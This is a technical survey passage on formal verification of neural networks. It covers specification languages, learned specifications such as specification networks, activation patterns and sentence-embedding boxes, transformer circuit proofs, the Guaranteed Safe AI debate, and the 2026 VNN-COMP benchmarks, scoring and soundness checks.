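For a handful of robustness queries, a short script that writes VNN-LIB files is probably enough, whereas a specification language adds a large program that the user has to trust. Vehicle's training and verification parts contain 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python. The Agda proofs cover a formal model of the translation, so the Haskell code may still contain mistakes. Such a compiler should prevent errors in negating properties, but one early release fixed a bug in which the compiler itself negated certain properties incorrectly.

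A home-made script can contain the same bug and has no type checker. With Vehicle, the user can at least print the queries and recalculate a few bounds by hand, such as the 0.90625 in the car example.

Exported results can also go out of date. Agda and Rocq can use Vehicle to check whether the network file has changed since verification. Isabelle/HOL and Imandra cannot do this yet, so someone could retrain the network and the old assumption would stay in the proof.

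Support for verifiers also lags behind. Marabou was Vehicle's only verifier in 2022 and is still the only one it can run. Vehicle can write VNN-LIB queries for other verifiers, but the user then has to run them and combine the answers. Verifying non-linear specifications will have to wait until the solvers that could handle them support VNN-LIB 2.0. CAISAR works with many more verifiers but reads only part of ONNX. OCaml's *package caisar* lists operator set version 13 as supported.

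Both languages also have less public evidence of use than VNN-LIB. The car, the vancomycin controller and the ACAS Xu comparison all come from the tools' own developers, and Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy scenario. CAISAR's developers report industrial use, but those cases are not public. In May 2026 the latest Vehicle release on the Ecosyste.ms list was about nine months old, so new users may need to check that the tutorials match their installed version.

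## Properties that are hard to write as formulas

A specification language makes a property shorter to write, but someone still has to define all its terms, which is hard for terms such as "pedestrian" or "harmful advice". Researchers have tried replacing the missing definition with something learned from data, such as a second neural network, a pattern of active neurons, an image generator or a region of sentence vectors. This makes the verification query precise, but its usefulness depends on how well the substitute matches the concept.

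### A second network as the definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, train a second network g to recognise the concept and call it a specification network. If f is the driving network under test, the rule about stop signs becomes

∀x: g(x) = yes ⇒ f(x) = decelerate.

The query is whether any image makes g output "yes" while f outputs something other than "decelerate". Xie and colleagues use Albarghouthi's notation with one call to each network, and the solver receives the formulas for both. They needed only small changes to Marabou, mainly to let it accept several networks. (Their theorem about the translation has a misprint. The property holds when the negated formula is unsatisfiable, not satisfiable.)

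A proof of this kind only establishes that f agrees with g. Take the two-neuron network from the first section as f, which outputs class 1 when x1 > x2. If g outputs "yes" when x1 > x2 + 0.1, then f outputs class 1 whenever g outputs "yes", so the property holds. If g outputs "yes" when x1 > x2 − 0.1, the input (0.5, 0.55) is a counterexample. Neither result shows which network has the correct boundary. If g were a copy of f, the property would hold regardless of what f had learned.

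Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that public repositories or certification bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could supply specification networks. These measures make shared mistakes less likely but don't rule them out. If both networks fail to detect stop signs covered in snow, the property can hold even though the car doesn't brake for them.

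Xie and colleagues tested small classifiers for handwritten digits and German traffic signs. One property required the classifier f to output a class whenever g, a detector for that class, found it. For traffic signs, f had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, g had three of 5, and the images were only 16 by 16 pixels. Every traffic-sign network had this property, which they attribute to the low resolution. The property would also hold if g never output "yes", but a second query can rule this out. The traffic-sign networks had counterexamples to the other two properties tested, and the digit networks had counterexamples to all three, apart from one timeout.

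Because these properties cover every array of pixels, many counterexamples are noise, for which the output of g means little. A specification network can help here too. An *autoencoder* is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does this badly for inputs unlike its training data. With an autoencoder as g and a distance d, the property

∀x: d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε ⇒ P(x, f(x))

applies P only to inputs that the autoencoder reproduces well. In the digit experiments, none of the counterexamples found without this condition looked like a digit, while the two examples shown with it did. Such counterexamples are more useful for debugging, although an autoencoder may also reproduce some images that nobody would call a digit.

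The tested formula is weaker than the property described, which is correct classification with high confidence. The formula only requires high confidence whenever f predicts class c, so a network that confidently classifies every 7 as a 1 can satisfy it.

### Patterns of active neurons

Geng and colleagues found that verifiable neighbourhoods of training images contain no test images. They define regions by which of the network's ReLU neurons are on (positive) and which are off. To find a pattern for the digit 1, they run the network on all training images of that digit. They keep the neurons that are on for at least a fraction δ of the images and those that are off for at least that fraction. An input follows the pattern if all the kept neurons are in the expected state. The property is that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern as a 1.

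In the two-neuron network, the pattern for class 1 is "first neuron on, second neuron off". It covers every point where x1 > x2, which is half of the unit square of inputs. The largest robust box around (0.8, 0.2) covers only a quarter of that square.

Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer inputs follow it. These are the figures for the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images:

| δ | Test images of 1 that follow the pattern | Test images of other digits that follow it |
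|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network assigns class 1 to every input that follows the pattern, however far the input is from the training data. The proof covers 84% of the test images of that digit. For the other digits, between 71% and 82% of the test images follow the corresponding pattern. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits with this δ. With δ = 1, they could construct such inputs for every pair of digits.

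They also combined patterns with distance, requiring robustness only for inputs that are within a given radius and follow the pattern. They tested this on seven digit images with known counterexamples within a radius of 0.05. With δ = 0.99, all seven passed at that radius and six passed at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, three of seven images passed at a radius of 0.12, ten times the original radius, though only against a single rival class. Geng and colleagues describe this as an input space 10³⁰⁷² times bigger. That figure is the increase in the volume of the whole ball, but the proof covers only the part that follows the pattern, so an attacker can still use the original counterexamples.

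The proof is more useful if the deployed system checks the pattern, which takes only one run of the network. The system could then accept the network's answers for inputs that follow the pattern and pass other inputs to a person. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express the pattern as a precondition with `declare-hidden`.

A pattern cannot show whether the network has learned the right concept, because the pattern comes from the network itself. If the correct boundary in the two-neuron example were x1 = 2·x2, the same pattern and proof would still hold. Geng and colleagues show a test image that follows a pattern for 1 although its label is 7. They attribute such cases to noisy data because the images look ambiguous to people too, but only a person looking at the image can judge whether that is right.

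### Generated images as the input set

Semantic robustness requires a mathematical procedure that turns a description of a scene into an image. A generator, which is a network trained to produce images, can serve as that procedure. The user feeds the generator's images into the network under test and limits the generator's inputs instead of the pixels. Ladner and colleagues describe several VNN-COMP benchmarks that use this setup.

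The benchmark on real-world distribution shifts connects a generator to a digit classifier. The generator takes an image and a short vector, called a latent code, that describes how to slant the digit. The query fixes the image and lets the latent code vary within a ball around a typical value. The property holds if the classifier gives the correct class for every image the generator produces from these inputs. A box of pixel values that included all the slanted versions would also include many other images, as with changes in brightness.

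The combined network has 792 inputs. Of these, 784 are pixels, which leaves eight for the latent code. The VNN-LIB example by Cordeiro and colleagues also has 792 inputs, so it may come from this benchmark and not contain an error.

In another benchmark, a generator network produces an image of a vehicle ahead, as seen by a car's camera. Its five inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network, the discriminator, uses the image to estimate the distance. The query limits each input to a small range, and the property is that the estimated distance stays within a range slightly wider than the one set for the input distance. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, but the verifier only has to search a five-dimensional input space.

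A third benchmark connects an image generator to a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading error and two latent numbers. An engineer can therefore write the property in terms of the aircraft's position and heading, without defining what a taxiway looks like.

These proofs cover only what the generator can produce. If it never produces foggy images, the proof doesn't cover fog, and if it produces distorted digits, the classifier has to handle those too. In the camera benchmark, the generator and discriminator were trained together. If the generator places a vehicle too close and the discriminator misestimates the distance by the same amount, the property still holds despite both errors. Comparing generated images with real ones can reveal such faults, but it only tests samples and can't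 prove that the faults are absent.

### Boxes around sentences

For text, small changes to the input are hard to define, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Casadio, Komendantskaya and two colleagues built the safeNLP benchmark around vectors that represent whole sentences. It uses two datasets, one on users asking a chatbot whether it is human and one on medical questions, each with a positive and a negative class. The pipeline has four steps:

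1. Take a sentence from the positive class, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Generate variants with the same meaning by altering characters and words, and by having the language model Vicuna reword the sentence.
3. Turn each variant into a vector, called an embedding, with the language model Sentence-BERT. In the benchmark, each embedding has 30 numbers.
4. Find the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.

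The property requires the classifier to assign every point in the box to the positive class. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,000 parameters. Each of the 1,080 queries has a 20-second limit. Ladner and colleagues include a description of two networks, one per dataset, but list only one in their statistics.

A proof about such a box does not cover all paraphrases of the sentence. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "Are you a robot?" at (0.2, 0.5) and its variant "Am I talking to a machine?" at (0.4, 0.3). The box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first dimension and from 0.3 to 0.5 in the second. Another paraphrase, "Is there a person on the other end?", might be at (0.45, 0.4), outside the box, so the proof doesn't apply to it. "Do you like robots?" might be at (0.3, 0.4), inside the box, so the property requires the classifier to treat it as the same question.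 In 30 dimensions, a box has about a billion corners, and most of its volume may not correspond to any sentence.

This is an extreme case of the embedding gap, because the encoding is done by a language model that the verifier does not analyse. The property also covers only the positive class, so a classifier that labels every sentence as positive would pass all 1,080 queries. A classifier's accuracy on negative sentences needs a separate test. The benchmark description suggests using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models. The proof would then cover only the filter, not the larger model's reply.

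### What researchers have proved about language models

By late 2026, researchers had proved properties of some transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but these properties are much narrower than "gives no harmful advice". Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verifies *circuits*, small sets of components that carry out one task. In one task the circuit has to choose a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one. Somani checks four properties over a fixed list of prompts:

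| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | On every prompt, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program |
| Invariance | Prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways lead to the same choice |
| Edge necessity | For each connection in the circuit, there is a prompt where removing it changes the choice |
| Robustness | Small changes to the circuit's final internal vector never change the choice |

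All four held for two circuits in a model with about 8,000 parameters, over 128 inputs per task. They also held for a quotation-mark circuit in a language model the size of GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters), over 1,280 prompts. Checking the larger circuit took 67 seconds.

To make this possible, Somani had to replace two of the larger model's standard functions with piecewise-linear ones, remove the normalisation layers, and substitute a short program for the attention head in the circuit. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The verified circuit has only three connections, while an exact circuit for the similar task of matching brackets needed all 144 attention heads. Somani states that the proof applies to this constructed circuit and not to the original model.

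With a finite list of prompts, one can also check equivalence by running them all, as Somani points out. Robustness covers infinitely many vectors, but only one linear step remains after the final internal vector, so a short formula settles it. The choice y is safe from changes of up to ε in each coordinate if, for every other candidate t,

m > ε · ‖u_y − u_t‖₁,

where m is the lead of y over t, u_y and u_t are the weights that produce their scores, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. The properties also compare only the two quotation marks with each other. They would hold even if the model gave a higher score to some other word.

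Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a different property of circuits, that the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region. To check this, they place the circuit next to the network and give both the same input, much like the two-copy construction for hyperproperties. Only 10% to 47% of circuits chosen by testing samples had this property, depending on the dataset. Circuits chosen with a verifier always had it and were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average instead of less than a second. All the networks were image models, so the results don't show whether the method works on language models. The property also only requires the circuit to match the network, even where the network is wrong.

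VNN-COMP includes two transformers, but they also classify images. They have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. The 200 queries concern local robustness to changes of 1/255 per pixel. The networks classify only about 60% of unmodified images correctly.

Other researchers are looking for different mathematical descriptions of language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes relating types of transformer to automata, whose abilities and limits are well understood. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to the text that language models generate, and *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) is about programs that correspond to transformers.

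### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to verify what an AI system does to the world as well as what it outputs. Their framework has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
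- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The verifier can return a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound that improves with more computation.

The framework needs a world model because harm depends on what happens after the output. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Advice to take aspirin may help one person and endanger another, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. They consider forbidding only advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

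The paper ranks safety specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as those for ACAS Xu, fit level 3. Level 4 uses logical formulas with neural networks representing some of the concepts, as in Xie and colleagues' rule about stop signs. It shares that rule's weakness, because the guarantee depends on networks that nobody has verified against the concepts they represent.

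### Can anyone specify safety in an open world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that such guarantees apply to a simplified model of the world, not to the world itself. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers could guarantee that its software would run as designed but had no proof that the lander would land safely. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time analysing specific threats directly. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich goes further, arguing that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect measure of what we do not know.

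Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe for n steps according to the model. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. It also requires a reliable value for ε, but Dietterich considers it impossible to estimate how often a model will fail in situations nobody has foreseen.

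*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the position paper, argues that a world model has to be correct but need not be exact. For example, it can state that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. According to the post, one can rule out that a virus infects people by showing that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole human body. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that may be acceptable in safety engineering. Biologists would still have to establish that the model includes every way into a cell, because a verifier cannot check this.

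The post also suggests proving a weaker property. An advanced controller runs alongside a simpler backup, and the verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next few steps. A monitor compares the world model's predictions with what happens and switches to the backup when they differ. This avoids the need for a general definition of safety, but it requires a backup that is known to be safe and enough time to switch. A power plant may meet both requirements, but switching to a backup cannot undo a chatbot's advice once someone has followed it.

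Both the paper and the post also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, since other people can then examine them. But it does not address Hatfield-Dodds's doubt that the proof adds much once they are written down.

AI has become far better at proving theorems since 2024. Dickson accepts that it is likely to help with proofs, but considers modelling and specification the harder part of the work. Dickson also expects AI assistants to help with that part, for instance by finding surprising consequences of a draft specification, while people continue to check the result.

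The two sides largely agree about chatbots. The post concedes that the framework is not a promising way to make them safe, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. It recommends the approach for systems that scientists can already describe well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

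## Benchmark collections as worked specifications

The benchmarks from VNN-COMP, the yearly competition between verifiers, include finished specifications for power grids, collision avoidance, drone control and database software. Anyone can download them together with the networks. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' descriptions of most of the 2026 benchmarks and give the results for all of them. Readers can see from the files how other people turned a requirement into inequalities that a verifier accepts, and from the results how hard the queries were to answer.

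### How the competition organises its problems

An *instance* consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A *benchmark* is a set of related instances, such as one digit classifier with 100 different images. The 2026 edition had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances. The teams that enter tools vote on the benchmarks, and those with support from at least half of the voters form the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. The other six went into an extended track. (An overview table in the report places ml4acopf, LSNC and several others in the extended track, but the organisers scored them in the regular one.)

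A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. Timeouts and "unknown" answers score zero. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add them up across benchmarks. Cersyve, the smallest benchmark in the regular track with 12 instances, therefore counts as much as safeNLP, the sentence benchmark from the previous section, with 1,080.

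VNN-COMP asks proposers for networks, specifications and a way of generating new instances from a random seed. The generating script may be more useful to copy than the specifications themselves, because it shows how a data point becomes a query. Apart from ordinary robustness, these are the patterns most worth copying:

| Requirement | What the query looks for | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Never give certain advice in a described situation | a situation of that kind where the advice gets the best score | ACAS Xu |
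| Keep prediction errors small | an input from one interval whose output leaves the matching interval | NN4Sys |
| Never lower the output when the input rises | two ordered inputs whose outputs are in the wrong order | NN4Sys |
| Keep a controlled system safe indefinitely | a state in the certified set that is unsafe or leads out of the set | cersyve |
| Bring a controlled system to its target | a state from which an energy-like quantity fails to fall | LSNC |
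| Respect physical limits | an input for which the violation exceeds a tolerance | ml4acopf |
| Stay close to a simpler model | an input where the two differ by more than a margin | LinearizeNN |
| Keep detecting an object | a changed image in which every bounding box misses the object | YOLO |

### ACAS Xu, from a sentence to inequalities

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are the oldest benchmark in the field. Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ at which it appears, its heading ψ relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

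The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The competition uses ten properties, one more than Cordeiro and colleagues count. It checks the first four on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which gives 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances.

Property 3 is the rule that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. To make this precise, someone has to choose numbers for "directly ahead" and "towards". The 2017 Reluplex paper gives these limits, with angles in radians, distance in feet and speeds in feet per second:

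- directly ahead: −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
- moving towards the aircraft: ψ ≥ 3.10
- distance: 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800
- speeds: v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict", with score y0, does not have the lowest score. In other words, at least one other score is lower:

y0 > y1 ∨ y0 > y2 ∨ y0 > y3 ∨ y0 > y4.

The query needs the negation, which replaces every "or" with "and":

y0 ≤ y1 ∧ y0 ≤ y2 ∧ y0 ≤ y3 ∧ y0 ≤ y4.

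A tie for the lowest score therefore counts as a violation. The last step converts the limits into the networks' scaled units, where 1,500 feet becomes about −0.304 and 1,800 feet becomes about −0.299.

The inequalities cover much less than the English sentence. They exclude slower aircraft, as well as an intruder directly ahead at 1,400 feet, which is more dangerous than the ones they cover. The heading ψ runs from −π to π, and both ends of that range mean a head-on approach, but ψ ≥ 3.10 includes only the positive end. The property therefore covers an intruder whose heading is 178 degrees from one's own but not one at −178 degrees. An engineer who copies this specification should add a second box for the negative end and reconsider the limits on distance and speed.

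The choice of networks also matters. The Reluplex paper left out three networks when it tested property 3. These cover the cases with the longest time before the aircraft lose vertical separation, where "clear of conflict" may be good advice even with an intruder straight ahead. The competition includes all three, so a counterexample in this benchmark does not always indicate a fault. In 2026, 47 of the 186 instances had counterexamples.

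ACAS Xu is a good benchmark to practise on because verifiers can now check it quickly. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a new tool called Vibecheck each solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance.

### Databases and error bounds

NN4Sys contains networks that replace parts of computer systems. One kind, a *learned index*, takes the key of a database record and predicts where the record is stored. Its specification is a list of paired input and output intervals. For every key in an input interval, the predicted position must fall in the matching output interval.

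Suppose the records with keys 500 to 510 are stored at positions 40 to 44, and the software searches up to ten places on either side of the prediction. To find every record, the prediction must lie between 34 and 50. The query is then

500 ≤ x ≤ 510 ∧ (y < 34 ∨ y > 50).

A specification can check many intervals at once by joining such queries with "or". A sat answer then means that at least one interval fails, and the counterexample shows which. No one has to choose a radius, because the database already determines the correct answer for every stored key.

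The benchmark's other networks estimate how many rows a database query will return or choose the quality of a video stream. Besides error bounds, the proposers require monotonicity, which they describe as a larger output for a larger input. Anyone copying this property should also allow equal outputs, because extending a search from one month to two cannot reduce the number of rows but may well leave that number unchanged.

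A real learned index is a tree of networks in which the first network's output determines which network runs next. Verifiers cannot easily handle this switching, so the NN4Sys proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 NN4Sys instances, but a proof about the single network does not carry over to the tree.

### Controllers that must stay safe or settle down

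Chaining copies of a controller together covers only a fixed number of steps. To avoid that limit, the cersyve benchmark uses a *safety certificate*, a second network V that marks out a set of states the system should never leave. The proposers require two properties, constraint satisfaction and forward invariance. In a common notation, where h(s) ≤ 0 means that state s is safe and s′ is the state one step later, they are

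V(s) ≤ 0 ⇒ h(s) ≤ 0,

V(s) ≤ 0 ⇒ V(s′) ≤ 0.

The first formula ensures that every state in the certified set is safe. The second ensures that the system stays in the set for one more step and, by induction, for any number of steps.

A trolley must stay within 3 metres of the middle of a track, and its certificate is V(s) = |s| − 2. If the controller halves the trolley's distance from the middle at each step, both formulas hold, and a trolley that starts within 2 metres always stays within the limit. If the controller instead overshoots, so that s′ = −1.2s, a trolley at 2 metres moves to 2.4 metres on the other side. It is still within the 3-metre limit, but it has left the certified set, so the second formula fails. Two steps later the trolley is about 3.5 metres from the middle, which is past the limit.

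A certificate that is positive everywhere satisfies both formulas, because its certified set is empty. A user should therefore add a query for a starting state with V(s) > 0. An unsat answer shows that the guarantee covers every starting state.

The query covers the whole bounded state space, which has two to six dimensions, rather than only neighbourhoods of data points. A single ONNX file contains the certificate, the controller, the constraints and a model of the physical system, so the proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate. The property holds in six of the 12 instances and has counterexamples in the other six. Each control task comes with a pre-trained certificate and a fine-tuned one, which may explain the even split.

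LSNC asks for more than safety, because the controlled system, a drone moving in two dimensions, must also settle at its target. The standard tool for this is a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and lower after every step. Each specification covers a ring of states, so the core of the query is

c1 < V(x) < c2 ∧ V(x′) ≥ V(x).

The lower limit c1 excludes the target from the query, since V cannot fall below zero there. The proposers chose the rings at random, but a guarantee for a whole region requires rings that cover it without gaps.

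The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how long a query will take, because the size and shape of the input region matter too. The proposers of the drone benchmark trained a small ReLU network to imitate the equations of a real drone, which kept the sines and cosines in those equations out of the benchmark. The network has only 275 parameters. Of its 80 properties, 68 hold, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of them. In contrast, four tools each proved at least 15 of the 18 instances for VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those 18 instances let only a single pixel change.

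### Properties that moved into the network

VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express some of these requirements. Two benchmarks work around this by having the network compute part of the property.

LinearizeNN concerns the taxiing aircraft of the previous section, whose controller steers from generated camera images. Its authors had approximated the controller with a set of linear formulas, each valid in one region, because formulas are easier to analyse than a network. The property is that the approximation is accurate:

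Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U,

where Ax + b is the linear formula for the region and L and U are the permitted errors. Both limits depend on the input x, and version 1.0 could not compare outputs with inputs. The authors therefore added a connection that carries the inputs past the network to its output, followed by a linear layer for the formula.

For example, let p be the aircraft's distance from the centre line and a its heading error, and suppose the formula is −0.7p − 0.4a with a permitted error of 0.05. The extended network can return

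z = f(p, a) + 0.7p + 0.4a,

which is the difference between the controller and the formula. The query only has to ask whether z can be below −0.05 or above 0.05.

In ml4acopf, the added part is much larger. Grid operators regularly solve an optimisation problem called AC optimal power flow to decide how much each generator should produce. A network can predict the solution from the demand for power, but its prediction may break the laws of physics or overload a line. The benchmark checks four kinds of constraint:

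- the power arriving at each point of the grid equals the power leaving it;
- the flow on each line stays within its limits;
- each generator stays within its capacity;
- each voltage stays within its permitted range.

The flow on a line depends on products of voltages and on the sine and cosine of an angle. VNN-LIB 1.0 has no sine or cosine, so the benchmark adds a second component that takes the predicted solution and calculates how much it violates each constraint. The specification compares each violation with a tolerance.

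The benchmark's constraints are worth copying, but its demand range and tolerance are not, because they were chosen by testing whether a standard attack could easily find a counterexample. This makes the problem suitably difficult for a competition, but a grid operator would derive the tolerance from what the equipment can withstand. The changes to demand also do not exactly match physical laws, according to the paper.

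This method can express almost any property that a network can calculate. However, the verified file is no longer the deployed one, a drawback that Roy and colleagues point out for merged networks in general. A wrong sign in the added layers changes the property without warning. One safeguard is to run the extended network on a few inputs and compare its output with a separate calculation. LinearizeNN would not need the extra layers under version 2.0, because an assertion can combine inputs and outputs. The power-grid benchmark would still need its second component, because version 2.0 can multiply variables but has no sine or cosine.

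### How much of the collection is robustness

Most instances do not look like these. One can count an instance as robustness if its inputs form a region around one given image or sentence and the network must keep the right class, or keep detecting the same object. By this rule, 2,227 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 66%, are about robustness. They come from 11 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Instances |
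|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers | 200 each |
| CORA | 180 |
| MetaRoom | 100 |
| Distribution shifts and YOLO | 72 each |
| Challenging certified training | 60 |
| Traffic signs | 45 |
| VGGNet-16 | 18 |

The count leaves out four benchmarks that are mixed, synthetic or undescribed. One of them, which covers predicting the remaining life of aircraft components, combines robustness with other properties. Including all four would raise the share to 78%. But safeNLP supplies nearly half of the total, and without it the share falls to 50%. Since every benchmark has the same weight, robustness accounts for 11 of the 24 benchmark scores.

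YOLO is one of two robustness benchmarks with unusual specifications. Its network is an object detector that proposes five bounding boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid. The property requires at least one box to keep predicting the original object with enough confidence. It allows the network to detect objects that are not there, so ruling out false detections that could make a car brake would require a second property.

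MetaRoom is about a robot's camera that moves slightly. Its specification is a box that bounds each pixel by its lowest and highest values during the movement. A box is easy for a verifier to read, but the movements in the description are tiny, for instance a hundredth of a millimetre, so a proof at that scale is far from a guarantee for a camera on a moving robot.

Only four benchmarks, with 200 instances in total, require VNN-LIB 2.0, and all four are in the extended track. Judging by their names, they cover non-linear constraints on a cruise control, monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, comparisons between ACAS Xu networks with the same structure, and a network with several types of input. The report does not describe them, so readers have to work out the properties from the files. All 50 monotonicity instances have counterexamples, but the results alone do not show whether the networks are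 faulty or good collision advice is not monotone.

### Results in 2026

Eleven teams entered 13 tools. These are some of the results for the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400:

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
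| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months using the coding agent Claude Code, which wrote most of the code. It solved 92% of the instances and gave no wrong answers. Building a competitive verifier used to take a research group years, so this result shifts effort towards deciding what to verify.

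SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline. It runs an adversarial attack, then tries two quick methods of bounding the outputs, and stops if neither works. It solved 46% of the instances, including 149 of 150 on a malware classifier and 147 of 180 on the CORA benchmark, only five fewer than the best tools. Someone whose query resembles those two benchmarks may not need an elaborate verifier. But on CIFAR-100, SuperSimple found counterexamples and did not prove any properties, because the proposers had filtered out the images that a basic method could handle.

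### How the organisers check the answers

For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so an unsat answer counts as correct unless a competing tool refutes it. When tools disagree, the one that answered sat must supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that answered unsat loses 150 points.

SobolBox shows that a tool can earn points under this rule without proving anything. It samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs and answers unsat if none of them violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox earned full marks on LinearizeNN and one other benchmark, and only two of its answers were wrong. An engineer who needs a guarantee needs a proof, but a tool can earn these points with good guesses about whether a property holds.

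On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT answered unsat on all 200 instances and got full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT's answers may all be right, but the proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. A program that always printed "unsat" would have got the same score as ACT. The same is true of NN4Sys, VGGNet-16 and YOLO, where no tool found a counterexample either.

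Two benchmarks address this weakness. SoundnessBench, which contains planted counterexamples that attacks struggle to find, had 60 instances in 2026. Five tools proved 14 of them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for another 45. It answered the remaining instance incorrectly, its only error in the regular track. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

SAT ReLU uses 100 logical formulas whose answers its author knows beforehand. It turns each formula into a network and a query, much like the proof in Bollig's lecture notes. Half of the formulas have a solution and half do not, so a tool that always gives the same answer would get half of them wrong. Four tools solved all 100, but SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers. The organisers do not yet score tools against the known answers, but they intend to explore doing so.

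The number of wrong answers also includes sat answers with a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The final ranking does not fully reflect wrong answers, so both are worth checking when choosing a verifier. Because a benchmark score cannot fall below zero, NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers, all in two benchmarks, lowered its total score by at most 200 points, and it still came fourth.

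The 2026 tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on outputs, described in the first section, also affects what counts as an error. The organisers ignore a tool's reported outputs and run its counterexample through a fixed version of the ONNX software on a CPU. Suppose a violation requires y0 ≤ y1 and this run gives y0 = 0.50004 and y1 = 0.5. The counterexample misses the condition by 0.00004, which is within the tolerance, so sat and unsat both earn points.

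This seems to have happened in the cruise-control benchmark, which has 50 instances. α,β-CROWN answered unsat on 34 and Vibecheck answered sat on 17, which adds up to 51, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least one instance. Neither lost any points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the fixed software rounds its numbers too. An engineer should rerun any counterexample on the software and hardware that will run the network, and treat a violation this small as a sign that the property has no safety margin.

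### Speed, convenience and usefulness

In *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?*, Johnson (2025), one of the competition's general chairs, acknowledges that verifiers can now handle larger networks and more applications, but asks whether this progress has been useful so far. One reason for doubt is that a competition can reward tools for answering convenient questions quickly, whether or not anyone needs the answers.

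The charge about speed is only partly fair, because the organisers give no bonus for fast answers. A proof that takes 99 seconds scores the same as one that takes a second. Speed still matters because a benchmark's time limits may total at most six hours, so a property that takes an hour to check can appear only six times. The organisers made exceptions for LinearizeNN, which had 15 hours, and ml4acopf, which had 11.5. The CORA benchmark allows only 30 seconds per instance, with the stated aim of encouraging fast verification.

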